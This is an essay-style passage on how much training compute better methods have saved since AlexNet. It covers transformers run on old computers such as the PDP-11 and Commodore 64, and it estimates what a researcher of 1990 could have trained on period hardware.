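In 2020 Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI measured how much compute researchers had saved since AlexNet. By 2019 they could train a network to AlexNet's accuracy with 44 times less compute, while Moore's law would have made the same computation only 11 times cheaper. Over those seven years, better methods therefore reduced the cost of training more than better chips did. But AlexNet's cards had done arithmetic about 4 million times as fast as the 1989 Sun, and a 44-fold saving would make up for little of that difference. Hernandez and Brown also warned that their measure starts once a capability exists, so it leaves out the ideas that made AlexNet possible.

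By an often-cited estimate, better methods reduced the compute needed to train a language model to a given level of performance 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) found that this figure doesn't apply to networks of every size. If it did, a researcher with modern methods could have done remarkable things on a 1990 workstation. The paper defines the gain from a new method as the factor by which it reduces compute. If the old method needs C operations to reach some level of performance and the new one needs C/20, the gain is 20.

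They first removed modern improvements from a small transformer one at a time. Multiplying the separate gains suggested that the modern transformer should need 21.7 times less compute than an LSTM network. The measured gain was only 7.9, because the improvements overlapped. They then trained both kinds of network at several sizes and found that the transformer's advantage grew with compute:

| Training compute (FLOP) | Estimated gain over an LSTM network |
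|---|---|
| About 10^15 | 7.9 |
| 10^16 | About 20 |
| 1.3 × 10^22, typical of 2023 | 3,360 |

Two changes that help more at larger scale, the transformer and a better balance between network size and training data, accounted for 88 per cent of the largest gain, measured in orders of magnitude. The estimate for 2023 is also the least certain, because it extrapolates over several orders of magnitude from experiments whose largest transformer had 29 million weights. Small errors in the measured trend would change it a lot.

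The gain rises about 2.3-fold for every tenfold increase in compute between the last two rows. Extending the same trend down to LeNet-5's 2.5 × 10^12 operations leaves no gain. This extrapolation is too crude to take literally, and Karpathy got clear improvements with even less compute, though on digits and with very little data. Still, it suggests that the transformer would have done little for the text predictors of the 1990s.

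One objection is that researchers may have found methods that suit large computers because they had large computers. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that progress has favoured large scale but raises this as a possible explanation. If machines had stayed slow, researchers might have put the same effort into methods for small networks and saved much more compute at that scale. The plateau from 1960 to 1986 is a poor test of this, because so few people were working on neural networks. The size of the effect is also uncertain. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which estimates progress from benchmark scores, leaves measuring it to future work.

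### Modern networks on old computers

A few hobbyists have tried modern designs on old machines. *ATTN/11* (2026) is a small transformer written in assembly language for the PDP-11, a minicomputer introduced in 1970. It learns to reverse a sequence of eight digits. According to daily.dev, training takes 350 steps and five and a half minutes on a PDP-11/34A with 32 kilobytes of memory. A second daily.dev page lists a network size of 1,216 weights and a training time of three and a half minutes on a PDP-11/44 from 1979.

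The programmer used whole-number arithmetic and looked up exponentials in a table. He set the step size for each layer by hand because the Adam rule would have taken too much memory. If each step uses one sequence, training takes about 20 million operations, a small fraction of the total listed for the 1960 perceptron. An IBM 704 at full speed could have done those 20 million operations in half an hour.

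*ATTN/11* grew out of Xortran, a Fortran program that uses backpropagation to learn the parity of two inputs on an IBM 1130 from 1965, so a computer of the 1960s could train hidden layers. Neither program shows that such early machines could have trained a network to do useful work. Hackaday's *Training A Transformer With 1970s-era Technology* (2026) points out that *ATTN/11*'s task, reversing a list of digits, is trivial for an ordinary program.

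A Commodore 64, a 1980s home computer with a 1 MHz processor, can run a transformer with 25,000 weights, but needs about a minute for each token, or piece of text (adunk, in *Transformer AI Model Successfully Runs on Commodore 64 with 25,000 Parameters*). Training takes three times as much computation per token as running. At one character per token, a single training pass through the 7 million characters of the Brown corpus would take this machine 40 years.

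### What a researcher of 1990 could have trained

The next table gives estimates of how long several training runs would have taken on three machines of about 1990. The assumed speeds are 250,000 FLOP/s for the Sun-4 (as in the zip-code run), 6.8 million for a slow IBM RS/6000 and a billion for a supercomputer. Small networks would have run more slowly than that on the supercomputer.

| Training run | FLOP | Sun-4 | RS/6000 | Supercomputer |
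|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zip-code network, 1989 methods, 5.0% errors | 6.5 × 10^10 | 3 days | 3 hours | 1 minute |
| The same network with new methods, 1.6% errors | 2.3 × 10^11 | 10 days | 9 hours | 4 minutes |
| Cireşan's smallest network, 25 passes, under 1% errors | 1.2 × 10^13 | 18 months | 3 weeks | 3 hours |
| Cireşan's best network, 0.35% errors | 6 × 10^15 | 760 years | 28 years | 10 weeks |
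| AlexNet's accuracy with the methods of 2019 | 1.1 × 10^16 | 1,400 years | 50 years | 4 months |

The third row relies on Cireşan and colleagues' statement that their networks got below 1 per cent error after 20 to 30 passes through the training data, and leaves out the computation needed to deform the images. The network's 1.34 million weights would have filled 5.4 megabytes, which fits in the memory of a typical Sun-4. A researcher in 1990 with today's knowledge, an RS/6000 and 60,000 labelled digits could therefore have roughly matched LeNet-5's accuracy eight years early, even without convolutions.

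Photographs were out of reach for the same researcher. The four months on a supercomputer in the last row would have been possible in principle, but the researcher would also have needed ImageNet's 1.2 million labelled images. Language was even further out of reach. Training GPT-3 on the RS/6000 would have taken 1.4 billion years. In a month, the machine could perform 1.8 × 10^13 operations, enough to train a character-by-character transformer with 100,000 weights on four passes through the Brown corpus. Schmidhuber and Heil used about that much compute for their text predictor in 1994.

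These estimates assume that a researcher in 1990 already knew the ideas. Finding them could take far more compute than using them. Glorot and Bengio chose the step size for each type of network by running trials of 5 million weight updates, each based on ten images. For a network with five hidden layers of 1,000 units, one trial takes about 1.5 × 10^15 operations, or seven years on the RS/6000. Smaller networks would have shown some of the same effects, and Hochreiter worked out the vanishing gradient in 1991 mainly by mathematics. But a method such as dropout, whose value shows up only in experiments, was much easier to discover once researchers could train a network overnight.
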